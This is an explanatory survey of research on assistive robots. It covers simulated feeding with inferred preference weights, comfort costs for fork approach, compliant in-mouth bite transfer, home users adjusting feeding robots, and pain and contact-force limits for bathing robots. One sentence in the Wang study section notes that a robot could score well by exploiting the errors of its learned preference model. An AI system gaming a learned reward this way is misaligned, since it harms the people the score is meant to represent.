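The total human reward also makes the difference look small, because most of it comes from feeding the person successfully. With separate rewards, the three penalties take away about 7% of what the robot would otherwise earn. Whether a real person would consider the rougher robot only slightly worse depends on how closely their own priorities match the weights the researchers chose.

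### Predicting movement and estimating the weights

As a remedy, Qin and colleagues give the robot two extra modules. One takes the recent joint positions of both the robot and the person and predicts the person's joint positions over the next few steps. They train it to minimise the squared error of these predictions, which the robot's policy then receives along with its usual observations.

The prediction covers 10 simulator steps (1 second) at the start of an attempt, 8 steps (0.8 seconds) after the 50th step, and 5 steps (0.5 seconds) after the 100th. While the robot is still far from the face, it has to plan for where the head will be when the spoon arrives. Once the spoon is at the lips, the robot only needs to make small corrections.

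The other module estimates the person's preference weights. It builds on a method from Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. In that method, a person first demonstrates a task by steering the robot. The robot starts by treating all weight vectors $w$ of length 1 or less as equally likely, then updates their probabilities using the noisily rational model:

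$$P(w \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto \exp\left(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot \phi(\xi_i)\right)$$

Here $\phi(\xi_i)$ lists the features of demonstration $i$. Weights that give the demonstrations a high reward become more probable. Palan and colleagues then ask the person to choose between pairs of trajectories, because demonstrations are informative but often inaccurate, especially when someone steers an arm with many joints through a clumsy interface.

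Qin and colleagues leave out both the steering and the questions. They use the attempts that PPO has already stored for training as demonstrations, and they sample weights with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, a standard way of sampling from a distribution that is hard to calculate directly. As training goes on, the two policies stabilize and the attempts become more consistent, which should improve the estimates. They blend each new estimate with earlier ones so that a few odd attempts do not dominate.

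The robot then trains on the task reward plus the estimated preference reward. Qin and colleagues scale the preference reward by the robot's latest success rate, so it has little influence until the robot can deliver food. Otherwise, an untrained robot could avoid the penalties by staying away from the person.

There are two reasons to doubt that the module's estimate matches what the person wants. The first is that the robot and the person produce the stored attempts together. If the robot presses too hard, that force appears in the data as if it were part of a demonstration of good feeding, although the person may have been trying to get away from it.

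The other is that the formula above has no denominator. The full noisily rational model divides by a sum over everything the person could have done instead, and this sum also depends on $w$. Suppose a person is so careful that no food ever lands outside their mouth. The spill feature is then zero in every attempt, so the weight on spills drops out of the formula, and the robot learns nothing about one of the person's strongest preferences. With the denominator, the absence of spills would count as evidence, because the person could have behaved in ways that caused some. Palan and colleagues also leave out the denominator, but their questions give the robot another way to learn the weight. The formula Qin and colleagues print for their sampler adds a term in the weights, but that term does not involve the alternatives either.

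### Results in feeding, bathing and drinking

In feeding, the robot with both modules succeeded every time and earned an average human reward of 118.7 across the four preference settings, 9.6 points more than the robot trained on the task reward alone. Qin and colleagues also compared the two robots on three tasks with a single preference setting.

| Task | Human reward: task reward only | Human reward: both modules | Success rate | Sum of the three penalties |
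|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 99.3 | 108.1 | 95% to 100% | −11.7 to −3.4 |
| Bed bathing | 123.6 | 148.6 | 15% to 60% | −5.5 to −2.2 |
| Drinking | 344.2 | 415.4 | 90% to 100% | −56.0 to −17.2 |

Smaller penalties account for 94% of the gain in feeding, just over half in drinking and only 13% in bed bathing. Assuming each stray particle lost the robot 10 points, the number that missed the mouth in drinking fell from about 5.3 to 1.7 per attempt. In bed bathing, the rest of the gain presumably comes from the robot washing more of the arm, so the jump from 15% to 60% reflects the robot's skill at the task more than its treatment of the person. It is also unclear how much of the original failure in bed bathing came from the reward gap, since the comparison for this task has no robot trained on the shared reward.

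In feeding, the modules also raised the human reward on the three other robots that Qin and colleagues tried, with gains from 3 points on the PR2 to 27 on the Jaco. Part of the Jaco's gain reflects a weak baseline. When trained on the task reward, the Jaco scored 84.2 with PPO but 98.6 with TD3, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and the gain over the TD3 score is only 12.5 points.

The feeding average of 118.7 is higher than the 116.0 of the robot trained on the shared reward. This is surprising, because an estimate of the preferences can't be better than the preferences themselves. The shared-reward robot had no motion predictor, though, and training may not have found its best policy. Qin and colleagues could separate the value of the predictor from that of the right reward by giving the shared-reward robot a predictor too.

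The higher score also raises the estimate of how much is lost by leaving out the person's preferences. The best available behaviour must score at least 118.7, so the loss is at least 9.6 points, rather than the 6.9 calculated from the shared-reward robot's score. Both figures are approximate because the simulated person learns different habits with each robot.

### How much comes from inferring preferences

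To find out what each module contributes, Qin and colleagues also trained a robot with the motion predictor alone.

| | Neither module | Motion prediction | Both modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reward | 109.1 | 118.2 | 118.7 |
| Penalty for stray food | −2.7 | −2.9 | −0.7 |
| Penalty for force away from the mouth | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Penalty for force above 10 N, as printed | −18.6 | −4.6 | −0.3 |
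| Success rate | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100% |

Motion prediction alone produces 95% of the gain in human reward. Inferring the person's preferences adds less than half a point to the total, but greatly reduces the penalties for stray food and strong force.

The −18.6 figure conflicts with the main results, where the same robot has a high-force penalty of −4.6. The first figure is four times the second (18.581 versus 4.645), most likely because the first is a sum over the four preference settings and the second is their average.

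The figure for motion prediction alone, −4.6, can therefore be read in two ways. If it is an average, motion prediction does not reduce strong force, and preference inference removes 93% of the penalty. If it is also a sum, the average is about −1.2, so motion prediction removes three-quarters of the original penalty and preference inference removes 73% of the rest. On either reading, the robot presses less hard when it estimates the person's preferences.

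When Qin and colleagues add preference inference, the robot treats the person more gently, but the rest of the human reward falls by nearly as much as the three penalties shrink. If −4.6 is an average, the penalties shrink by 6.8 points but the human reward rises by only 0.4, so everything else in it must have fallen by 6.3. If −4.6 is a sum, the penalties shrink by 3.3 points and everything else falls by 2.9. One possible reason is a slower approach, if the task reward at each step depends on how close the spoon is to the mouth.

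Luck in training could also produce differences of this size. Qin and colleagues trained the full system with four different rules for blending old and new estimates in one preference setting, and the human reward ranged from 103.7 to 113.7. As the share of the older estimates rose from none to half, the penalty for stray food went from −2.5 to −6.5, then −2.0, then −0.5. The largest share produced both the best total and the largest high-force penalty. This erratic pattern looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the blending rule.

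There is some independent evidence that motion prediction helps. In *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) trained assistive robots on one population of simulated people and tested them on people who behaved differently. Robots did better when they learned from the history of the interaction and practised predicting the person's actions. A robot that predicts motion can also keep learning with a new person, because it can check each prediction against the person's next movement, whereas a robot that estimates preference weights has no such way to correct its estimates.

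### The strength of a preference

A robot needs to estimate how strong a person's preferences are compared with their wish to be fed, as well as which preferences matter more than others. The limit on the length of the weight vector makes this difficult. The weights in Setting 3 have the same proportions as those in Setting 0 but are a tenth as large, so the person in Setting 0 would give up ten times as much task reward to avoid the same spill.

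The limit is harmless in Palan and colleagues' method because their weights cover the whole reward, including whatever counts as finishing the task, and multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant does not change which trajectory is best. Qin and colleagues estimate only the preference weights and add the result to a task reward of fixed size. Halving those weights can change the best trajectory, because the task then counts for twice as much relative to the preferences.

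The true weight vectors have a length of about 10 in Settings 1 and 4 and 5.1 in Setting 2, so an estimate limited to a length of 1 cannot reach them. Even with the right proportions, the robot would give the preferences in Setting 1 at most a tenth of their proper strength. In the invented spoon example, this means $\lambda = 0.1$, and the robot would still choose the fast and firm trajectory. Even within the limit, the formula without its denominator assigns a probability that, for any given proportions, only rises or only falls as the weights get larger. It therefore never gives the true strength a higher probability than both weaker and stronger ones.

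The penalties still fell, perhaps because much of the roughness came from a reward that did not favor gentle motion, and even a very small weight corrects that. Underestimated weights would do more harm where the task and the person's preferences conflict. Qin and colleagues could test whether the module captures how strong the preferences are by comparing the estimated weights in Settings 0 and 3. If the two weight vectors have the same length, the robot has learned the proportions of the preferences but not their strength.

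A real person would also supply far less data. The estimates improve throughout training, which takes about 12 hours of computing for feeding and involves far more attempts than a person could take part in. Each simulated person also follows a policy trained to maximise a reward with these same three kinds of penalty, so the weights the robot is trying to estimate really exist. In the first version of the work, Qin and colleagues concluded that their framework improves user satisfaction. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they claim better alignment with human preferences "in simulated environments", which is closer to what they measured.

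### Asking for comparisons instead

An earlier method divides the reward in the same way but asks the person questions. Liu and Chen (2022), in *Task Decoupling in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction*, introduce it with a handshake. An engineer cannot predict how hard a particular person would like the robot to grip, but knows that the robot has to bring its hand to the person's. So the engineer can write a rough task reward for reaching the hand, and the robot can learn the grip by asking the person which of two handshakes they prefer.

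The total reward the robot trains on at time $t$ is

$$r_{\text{train}} = \lambda_t\, \hat r_{\text{task}} + \hat r_{\text{learned}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \lambda_0\, \frac{T - t}{T}$$

where $T$ is the length of training. The weight on the rough task reward falls steadily from $\lambda_0$ to zero. Three neural networks, trained on the person's answers, supply the learned reward as their average. The robot asks about the pairs of attempts on which the three networks disagree most.

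Liu and Chen used the feeding task in Assistive Gym, with a Baxter robot and a rough task reward equal to minus the distance between spoon and mouth. Early guidance from this reward helps because an untrained arm rarely gets near the mouth by chance, and a person who compares two useless attempts gives the robot little information about how to feed them. With the guidance, the robot did almost as well as one trained directly on the true reward, and better than robots that learned from comparisons alone.

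Task and preference are less separate than the handshake suggests. A simulated teacher answers the questions by comparing the total reward of the two attempts, including the reward for food reaching the mouth. By the end of training the rough task reward has faded out, so the learned reward has to represent everything the person wants. Liu and Chen have good reason to let the task reward fade, because a permanent reward for closeness would push the spoon forward even when the person wanted it to wait. Qin and colleagues keep the task reward throughout and bring in the preference reward as the robot becomes more successful. In both methods the robot learns to deliver food before it learns to do so gently.

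These comparisons can also show how strong a preference is. In the invented spoon example, someone who answers without mistakes and prefers the moderate trajectory to both of the others must have a weight on roughness between 0.2 and 3. The answers give this range because the person is weighing roughness against food. Asking which of two equally successful handshakes has the better grip would show the preferred force, but not how much a bad grip matters.

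The difficulty is that Liu and Chen's robot asked 50,000 questions. A real person would need about 556 hours to watch two 20-second attempts for each one.

Liu and Chen also tried imperfect teachers, including one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and one that gives more weight to the end of each attempt, and the robot still learned well. However, their "noisy" teacher is an easy test because it rarely makes mistakes. It follows the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$, so it picks the better of two attempts 99.3% of the time when their rewards differ by only 5 points, and the rewards for whole attempts differ by tens or hundreds of points.

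### Fewer questions, and eight real people

In *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) repeated the feeding experiment with 5,000 comparisons. They compared Liu and Chen's method with three others, starting with a robot trained only on the task. The results below are for a simulated person who gives all preferences equal weight.

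| Method | Success rate | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the task only | 92% | 11.2 |
| Liu and Chen's method | 41% | 12.1 |
| Retraining the task-only policy on the learned preferences | 73% | 45.6 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 88% | 50.7 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result of Liu and Chen's method to the smaller number of comparisons. A change in the teacher could also have contributed. Their simulated teacher judges attempts by a preference reward that covers distance, speed, force and spills, but not whether food reaches the mouth. If the rough task reward fades to zero, as in the original method, the robot finishes training with no direct reward for feeding the person.

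Their own method leaves the task-only policy unchanged and adds a network that adjusts its actions. They train this network to keep each action close to the original while matching the policy's ranking of possible actions to the learned preferences. The robot therefore keeps most of its skill at delivering food. The preference scores overstate how well this works, because they come from the same learned model that guided the training. A robot could score well by exploiting that model's errors.

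Wang and colleagues then tested the robots on eight people, with an average age of 28. Each person compared 10 pairs of attempts by a physical Jaco arm and another 190 pairs on video. The researchers trained a separate model of each person's preferences on that person's 200 answers and used it to adapt the robot in simulation. Each person then rated the results on the physical arm from 1 to 5.

People rated the retrained robot as more personalised than the task-only one, but they were no more satisfied with it. It had learned, for example, to slow down for cautious people, but it sometimes stopped with the spoon too far from the mouth. People rated Wang and colleagues' own robot significantly higher than both on satisfaction and personalisation. The study is small, with three trials of each robot per person, but it suggests that adapting a feeding robot to someone's preferences can fail to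 make them more satisfied if the robot gets worse at bringing the food.

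## Comfort and bite size in robot-assisted feeding

In *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer*, Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues (2021) measured a similar conflict between considerate behaviour and delivering food, using a physical robot arm that feeds a person with a fork. The task includes getting a good-sized bite into the person's mouth, but the person also prefers that the arm stay out of their face.

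### Why the shortest path is a poor one

A planner that only minimises distance can make feeding uncomfortable and the bite too small. Suppose a baby carrot stands upright on the fork. To put it in end first, the robot has to turn the fork until it lies roughly parallel to the person's face, which brings the robot's hand very close to them. The shortest path also stops as soon as the tip is past the teeth, so the person can barely take a bite. Rolling the fork a quarter turn would be better, because the carrot would lie across the mouth from left to right and the hand would stay back, but minimising distance does not favour this motion.

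Belkhale and colleagues' robot estimates the food's shape from camera images, treats the mouth as a rigid elliptical tube, and samples final positions for the food until it has 150 that appear free of collisions. It reduces these to 15 representative ones. The planner then grows branching paths from the start and from each final position until they meet, and picks the path with the lowest total cost.

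### The two costs

The efficiency cost depends on how much food is left after the bite:

$$J_E = \left(\frac{V_f}{V_i}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here $V_i$ is the volume of the food before the bite and $V_f$ the volume left afterwards, assuming the person bites straight through it at the plane of the face. The cost is 0.79 if half the carrot is left and 0.46 if a tenth is left. Because of the cube root, the cost falls faster as less food is left. Going from 90% left to 80% lowers it by 0.04, while going from 10% to nothing lowers it by 0.46, so the planner favours the largest bites.

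The comfort cost describes a cone of acceptable space in front of the mouth. For a point on the robot or the food, it is

$$J_C^s(x, z) = 1 - \exp\left(-\alpha\, \frac{x^\top \Sigma(x)\, x}{z^2}\right)$$

where $z$ is the distance in front of the mouth, $x$ is the offset from a line running straight out of it, $\Sigma$ sets how much each direction matters, and $\alpha$ scales the whole. Because the formula compares the offset with the distance, the same offset costs more near the face. With $\alpha = 1$ and all directions equal, a part of the arm 5 cm off the line costs 0.06 at 20 cm from the mouth, 0.22 at 10 cm and 0.63 at 5 cm.

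The directions are not equal in practice. Belkhale and colleagues make the cost rise faster above the mouth than below it, because an arm there is in the person's line of sight. (They call $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix with smaller variances above the mouth, which has this effect only if the formula uses its inverse.)

To score a whole posture, the simulator sends out a grid of rays from the plane of the face. It adds up the cost at each point where a ray hits the food, fork or arm, and divides by the number of rays. A ray that hits nothing adds zero.

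The planner combines the two costs as follows. For a path through positions $p_0, \dots, p_i$ on the way to a final position $p_G$, the cost so far and the estimated cost still to come are

$$g = \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} \lVert p_{j+1} - p_j \rVert \,\bigl(1 + \gamma_C J_C\bigr), \qquad h = \lVert p_G - p_i \rVert + \beta_C J_C(p_G) + \beta_E J_E(p_G)$$

In $g$, each step counts as longer the higher the comfort cost $J_C$ is at its midpoint. With $\gamma_C = 1$, moving 10 cm through a region with a comfort cost of 0.6 counts as 16 cm, so a 14 cm detour at a comfort cost of 0.1 is better because it counts as only 15.4 cm. Bite size is counted only at the final position because the carrot's path there doesn't affect it.

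Belkhale and colleagues ran the planner on more than 500 simulated bites of carrot, strawberry, celery and cantaloupe. Lower is better in both columns.

| What the planner weights | Comfort cost | Efficiency cost |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Mostly comfort | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Mostly efficiency | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| The chosen balance | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Moving from distance alone to the chosen balance improves both costs, so much of the original discomfort arose because the objective ignored comfort. Shifting the weight further towards comfort lowers the comfort cost by only 0.03 but raises the efficiency cost by 0.42.

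### Six people and a lot of carrots

Belkhale and colleagues then fed carrots to six people aged 19 to 55, none with disabilities, because Covid-19 kept them from recruiting people with motor impairments. The carrots sat on the fork at four different angles, and the robot used four methods to approach the person: a fixed final orientation for the food, the efficiency cost only, the comfort cost only, and both costs. Each person experienced every combination twice, then rated how easily and how comfortably they could take a bite and ranked the four methods.

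Only the combination of costs beat the fixed pose with statistical significance on all three measures, though each cost alone did so on two of them.

| Significantly better than the fixed pose? | Ease | Comfort | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Efficiency only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People also ranked the combination significantly above either cost alone, and found it significantly easier to bite from than the comfort-only robot.

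A reward for comfort alone therefore also has a gap, because it leaves out the food. A robot that maximises it follows something like the slow trajectory in the invented spoon example, and would stay away altogether if the food did not have to finish near the mouth.

The comfort-only robot's comfort ratings were not significantly higher than those of the combination or the efficiency-only robot. One reason may be that the question asked whether people could comfortably take a bite, so an awkwardly placed carrot would lower the score even if the robot's approach was comfortable. Belkhale and colleagues also point to forces on the mouth from badly oriented food, jitter in the arm and small positioning errors, none of which the cone measures.

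The cone is a hypothesis about personal space, which Belkhale and colleagues took from research on how people react to robots moving near them. Their volunteers' reactions give it some support, since people tended to move back when the fork came from above and lean in when it came from below, and some said it should have approached from underneath. But the cone's shape and the balance between comfort and bite size are the same for everybody. The researchers set that balance at the bend in the simulated trade-off curve, where further gains on one measure make the other much worse. The bend's position depends on the two formulas and the food, so it would be the same for a person who has trouble swallowing and wants small bites. The method also doesn't account for speed, because the robot moved at a fixed speed.

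### Inside the mouth

The cone covers the approach, but some people cannot lean forward to take food from a fork and need the robot to put it inside their mouth. Shaikewitz, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing*, built a robot for this part of the meal. Its controller measures the force $f_m$ on the fork and adjusts the force the arm applies by

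$$\bar f_m = k_P f_m + k_I \int f_m\, dt$$

so that the fork gives way when the person pushes it. Larger values of $k_P$ and $k_I$ make it give way more.

A fork that yields to force is useful on the way into the mouth, because the person can nudge it to where they want it. But when the person bites down to pull the food off, a yielding fork moves with the food on the way out. Shaikewitz and colleagues therefore use two settings. During entry, $k_P$ is 7 and $k_I$ is 20 per second in every direction. During exit, they drop to 2 and 1 per second, but only for forces into and out of the mouth, so the fork still yields sideways and up and down. If a person applies a steady 0.3 N into or out of the mouth for half a second, the adjustment is 5.1 N with the entry setting and 0.75 N with the exit setting.

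The robot switches from entry to exit when it detects a vertical force above 0.3 N, which it takes as a bite, or after waiting 1.5 seconds. The time limit lets people refuse a bite by doing nothing. The robot aborts the movement if the force exceeds 3 N.

Eleven people without disabilities tried this robot, two versions that yielded by a fixed amount throughout, a robot that held the food outside the mouth, and a human feeder. They ate from a list of eight foods and ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 5. The table gives the median overall ranks.

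| Method | Successful bites out of 66 | Tofu and cheesecake | Berries, tomato and broccoli | Carrot and pineapple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate entry and exit settings | 62 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Less yielding throughout | 63 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| More yielding throughout | 59 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Food held outside the mouth | 65 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Human feeder | 66 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The most yielding of the three robots ranked last for every group of foods. It jerked, and people failed more often to get the food off the fork. As with the cone, maximizing one part of comfort, in this case how readily the robot yields, made the experience worse.

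Separate settings help mostly with soft food. For berries, tomato and broccoli, their median rank ties with that of the less yielding robot. For rigid food, people preferred the less yielding robot, because carrot and pineapple grip the fork and come off more easily when the fork holds still. Even with carrot, though, some people wanted more give so they could shift a piece that was slightly too big for their mouth, while others wanted less.

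Holding the food outside the mouth worked almost every time, and some people liked the control it gave them. It also required the most head movement, so it suited these volunteers better than many of the people who need a feeding robot. Shaikewitz and colleagues left the task of tuning the settings to each person for later work.

### What disabled users change at home

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports tests of a feeding robot with eight people with disabilities, and with a man with quadriplegia who used it to feed himself at home. Users can change how more recent feeding robots behave, and their changes are direct evidence about preferences that the designers left open.

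*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) began with interviews of 21 people who need help with eating. They made 46 types of request, and often wanted opposite things. One wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until just before it reached their head. Another, who has a tracheostomy (a breathing tube in the neck), has to eat slowly. When eating with others, one person wanted the robot to pick the bites without asking, while another felt that pressing a switch and waiting would take away their sense of control.

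The resulting robot accepts requests in ordinary language. A large language model translates each request into changes to a fixed list of settings, such as speed (low, medium or high), and the software rejects values outside a permitted range. Two people used it at home for three meals each. One, who has multiple sclerosis, told it, "Feed me as fast as you can", and the other, who has a spinal cord injury and very limited head movement, told it to stop talking.

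Pace matters partly because these robots are slow. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues had six people with motor impairments eat a meal with their robot on a university campus. The median time per bite ranged from 1 to almost 2.5 minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. One of the six then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. He enjoyed it at dinner, but found breakfast and snacks rushed because he felt he should be working. The same speed can suit a person at dinner but not at breakfast, so a single preference weight per person would miss part of what they want.

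Timing causes trouble mainly during conversation. The user with the spinal cord injury first signalled for a bite by opening their mouth, but talking kept triggering the signal, so they changed it to holding their mouth open for longer. The user with multiple sclerosis set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing, then spent a social meal watching the countdown and said afterwards that the wait should be much longer. Jenamani and colleagues report a maximum of 100 seconds for one such timer. If the same limit applies here, the software would not have allowed a longer wait.

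In *WAFFLE*, Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need for signals. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat pick up chewing, talking and head movements, and a model uses these to predict the number of seconds until the next bite. The robot advances when the prediction is at or below a threshold and stops when it is above. The user sets the threshold on a scale from 1 to 5, and a higher threshold makes the robot more assertive.

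In a test with 15 people without impairments, all of them found the sensor-based timing appropriate when they ate alone, while eight found it appropriate for a robot to offer a bite every 45 seconds. During conversation, 13 people found each method's timing appropriate, although most still preferred the sensors.

Two people with motor impairments then used the sensors at home and chose opposite ends of the scale. The person with a spinal cord injury used level 1 without trying any other, and the person with multiple sclerosis tried levels 1, 3 and 5 and kept 5. Both said the timing was right when they ate alone, but level 5 was slightly early when the user ate with others. The user with multiple sclerosis preferred the robot's timing to that of caregivers, some of whom offer food while she is still chewing or talking.

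The opposite choices suggest that a personal threshold matters, but Padmanabha and colleagues' other data show only a small benefit. Six people without impairments started and stopped the robot themselves while the researchers collected training data. Using the best threshold for each person instead of a shared one raised the model's agreement with their starts and stops from 67% to 70%. The two home users had used Jenamani and colleagues' robot before, and their conditions and equipment match those of the two people in that study, so both sets of home results almost certainly come from the same two people.

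Requests about how the robot feeds a person are the most relevant to Belkhale and colleagues' cone. Nanavati and colleagues' home user wanted the robot to approach from below his eye line, which is consistent with the cone. He could set its speed near his mouth, how far away it stopped and several positions it passed through, but no combination of settings produced that approach. When poor lighting made the robot's face detection unreliable, he did not want it to move towards him on its own at all. He found an arm position from which turning a single joint would bring the fork to his mouth, and made that movement himself with one button.

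During a social meal, the user with multiple sclerosis asked the robot to move back after every bite, because the arm stood between her and a companion on her right. The other user's companion sat across the table, and he sometimes forgot that the robot was there. How much an arm is in the way depends on where the other people are, so the cone, a cost measured only from the person's mouth, would not have met her request. *FEAST* handles this by letting the user ask, but *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) still describes building a single system that suits both social meals and individual preferences as an open challenge.

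Asking also has difficulties. When the user with multiple sclerosis wanted a button to signal the end of a sip, the language model also applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper, and fixing this took several more questions and commands. These users were also unusually well prepared, since they had helped develop the robots and co-authored the studies. Someone new to the robot might give up sooner, and so might the people around them. Nanavati and colleagues' home user expected that if setting up and adjusting the robot took too long, his caregivers would offer to feed him themselves, which he thought would be reasonable.

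## Contact force in robot-assisted bed bathing

A feeding robot touches a person mainly with its fork or spoon. A robot that washes someone in bed may also have to lean on them, because wiping the far arm means reaching across the torso. Its forearm can rest on the person's abdomen while another part of the robot presses on a shoulder. Earlier bathing robots used a flat tool that touches only a small region of skin at once, and *SkinGrip* (2024) replaced it with soft fingers that keep their whole surface against the limb. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) deals with contacts further up the robot's arm, where it touches the person without washing them.

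The task in their work is to move a sponge along a set path. They score it by the distance between where the sponge is and where it should be. For each body part $b$ that the robot touches, they also score how far the force exceeds the person's comfort threshold:

$$J_b = \max\bigl(0,\; f(b) - f^{\max}(b)\bigr)$$

Here $f^{\max}(b)$ is the threshold and $f(b)$ is the largest single contact force on body part $b$. Two contacts of 15 N on the abdomen therefore count as 15 N. Below the threshold the score is zero, so 5 N and 19 N score the same for someone who accepts 20 N.

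### Why easing one contact can load another

Suppose the robot's forearm lies across the abdomen and the shoulder, pressing with 20 N on the abdomen and 10 N on the shoulder. If the robot tilts its forearm to take 5 N off the abdomen while keeping the total at 30 N, the shoulder has to carry 5 N more. The robot could relieve both by lifting the whole forearm, but then the sponge may come off the skin.

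How much the robot can move while holding the sponge still depends on how many joints it has. Fixing the sponge's position and angle takes six numbers, so an arm with seven joints has one free movement left, much as a person with one palm flat on a table can still swing their elbow up and down. The robot can usually use that movement to bring one contact force to a chosen value, but not two at once.

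### Force that injures, force that hurts and force a person accepts

Safety research mostly measures pain. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, tested 112 people of working age at 28 points on the body. For slow pressure, an operator turned a crank that pressed a probe into the skin at 1 mm per second. The person released it with a switch as soon as the pressure became slightly painful. The blunt probe was a foam disc 3 cm across. For impacts, a pendulum struck the same point a little faster each time until the person reported pain. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense up beforehand.

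Slow pressure is the better model for a robot leaning on someone in bed, because the mattress stops the person from moving away. For this case Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 60 N on the abdomen. They set their limits at the 75th percentile of people's pain thresholds, following the convention behind some of the existing industrial limits, which means that about three-quarters of people already feel pain at the limit. Their fitted formula gives these shares for the abdomen:

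| Slow force on the abdomen | Women in pain | Men in pain |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 N | 7% | 2% |
| 25 N | 51% | 17% |
| 42 N | 83% | 48% |
| 60 N | 93% | 73% |

These figures are rough, since only about 40 people took this test and at most 13 were women. Behrens and colleagues say their limits fit a group that is 70% male, but for the abdomen their formula gives 53 N for such a group and 62 N, the printed limit, for men alone. Their other three abdomen limits also match the values for men alone, so the printed figures probably leave women out.

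Causing injury takes more force than causing pain. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the limit for the onset of pain, but they know of only one pilot study that examined the onset of injury in several people. Pain also spans a wide range of forces. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) pressed on 40 men in their twenties until they could bear no more pain, and found that both thresholds varied considerably between people. They wanted to know whether factories could raise their limits, because robots work slowly when they have to stay below the onset of pain.

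For someone being bathed, the force limit should be their comfort threshold, which is lower than their pain threshold and isn't measured by pain tests. Behrens and colleagues trained participants to tell discomfort from pain so that they would ignore the discomfort. Whether a person accepts contact also depends on more than force. Behrens and colleagues didn't test the chest muscle in women, out of respect for personal boundaries, although the probe would presumably have hurt no more there than elsewhere.

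As force increases, it normally becomes uncomfortable before it becomes painful, and painful before it causes injury. A person who has lost feeling in part of their body may be injured there without any discomfort or pain, so a bathing robot also needs a fixed force limit that doesn't depend on what the person reports.

### What the safety standards require

The best-known contact limits come from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), usually called ISO/TS 15066, which covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Whoever installs the robot must identify which parts of the body it might touch and whether the person could be clamped (quasi-static contact) or could recoil (transient contact). Behrens and colleagues summarise the standard as requiring that unintended contact not go beyond the onset of pain, with even slight injuries unacceptable. The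 force and pressure limits are in an annex marked as informative, and according to the introduction, the values are expected to change in later editions.

ISO still lists the 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066, as current but due for revision. Its content is now in ISO 10218-2, and BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of that standard, lists this addition among the main changes from the 2011 edition. The contact limits are again in an informative annex, and a separate clause covers how to verify them. Nelson Shea, who chaired the committee that introduced ISO/TS 15066, expects it to become a standard of its own eventually (*Warning! Explicit Content*, 2025).

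None of this applies directly to a bathing robot. ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), does not cover healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments or service robots. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) is more relevant. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is at the final draft stage and addresses physical contact with people, but it excludes medical uses.

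Even a robot that meets the industrial limits may hurt people. According to *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, ISO/TS 15066 allows up to 65 N on the face. Behrens and colleagues' curve for the chewing muscle, based on 18 people, puts the share hurt by a slow push of 65 N at about 89%. Pain measurements also differ between studies. An earlier study of 100 people, from which ISO took its pressure limits for small hard surfaces, put the 90th percentile for pain on the abdomen at 335 N per square centimetre. Behrens and colleagues used the same kind of probe on 11 people and calculated 49 N per square centimetre.

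Bathing also differs from factory work in ways that affect comfort. Industrial limits are meant for occasional accidents, whereas a bathing robot touches the person deliberately and repeatedly, for minutes at a time. The people in the pain tests had no conditions that might have caused complications. The device for slow pressure measured only force straight into the skin, while a sponge also drags sideways. Behrens and colleagues think force into the skin is the main cause of pain, but someone with fragile skin might mind the dragging more.

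### From a survey to newtons

Madan and colleagues start from the pain limits and reduce them. Their initial comfort threshold for a body part is

$$f^{\max}(b) = 0.7 \times f^{\text{pain}}(b) \times S(b)$$

where $f^{\text{pain}}(b)$ is Behrens and colleagues' limit and $S(b)$ is a sensitivity ratio: the number of times people in a survey chose that body part as acceptable to touch, divided by the number for the most popular part.

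The survey had 98 respondents with an average age of 58, and 49 of them reported a disability. They looked at a sketch of a home robot with soft, inflated parts. On a body map of 37 regions, they marked where they would be comfortable with the robot touching them for practical help, in an emergency, and as a gesture of sympathy. They chose the arms and hands most often and rarely chose the buttocks or genitals.

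Suppose people chose the abdomen, which has a pain limit of 60 N, 20 times and the most popular region 80 times. The ratio is 0.25, so the threshold is $0.7 \times 60 \times 0.25 = 10.5$ N. This happens to be close to the 10 N at which Assistive Gym starts to penalise force near the target. Based on the fitted curves, a force of this size would hurt few people.

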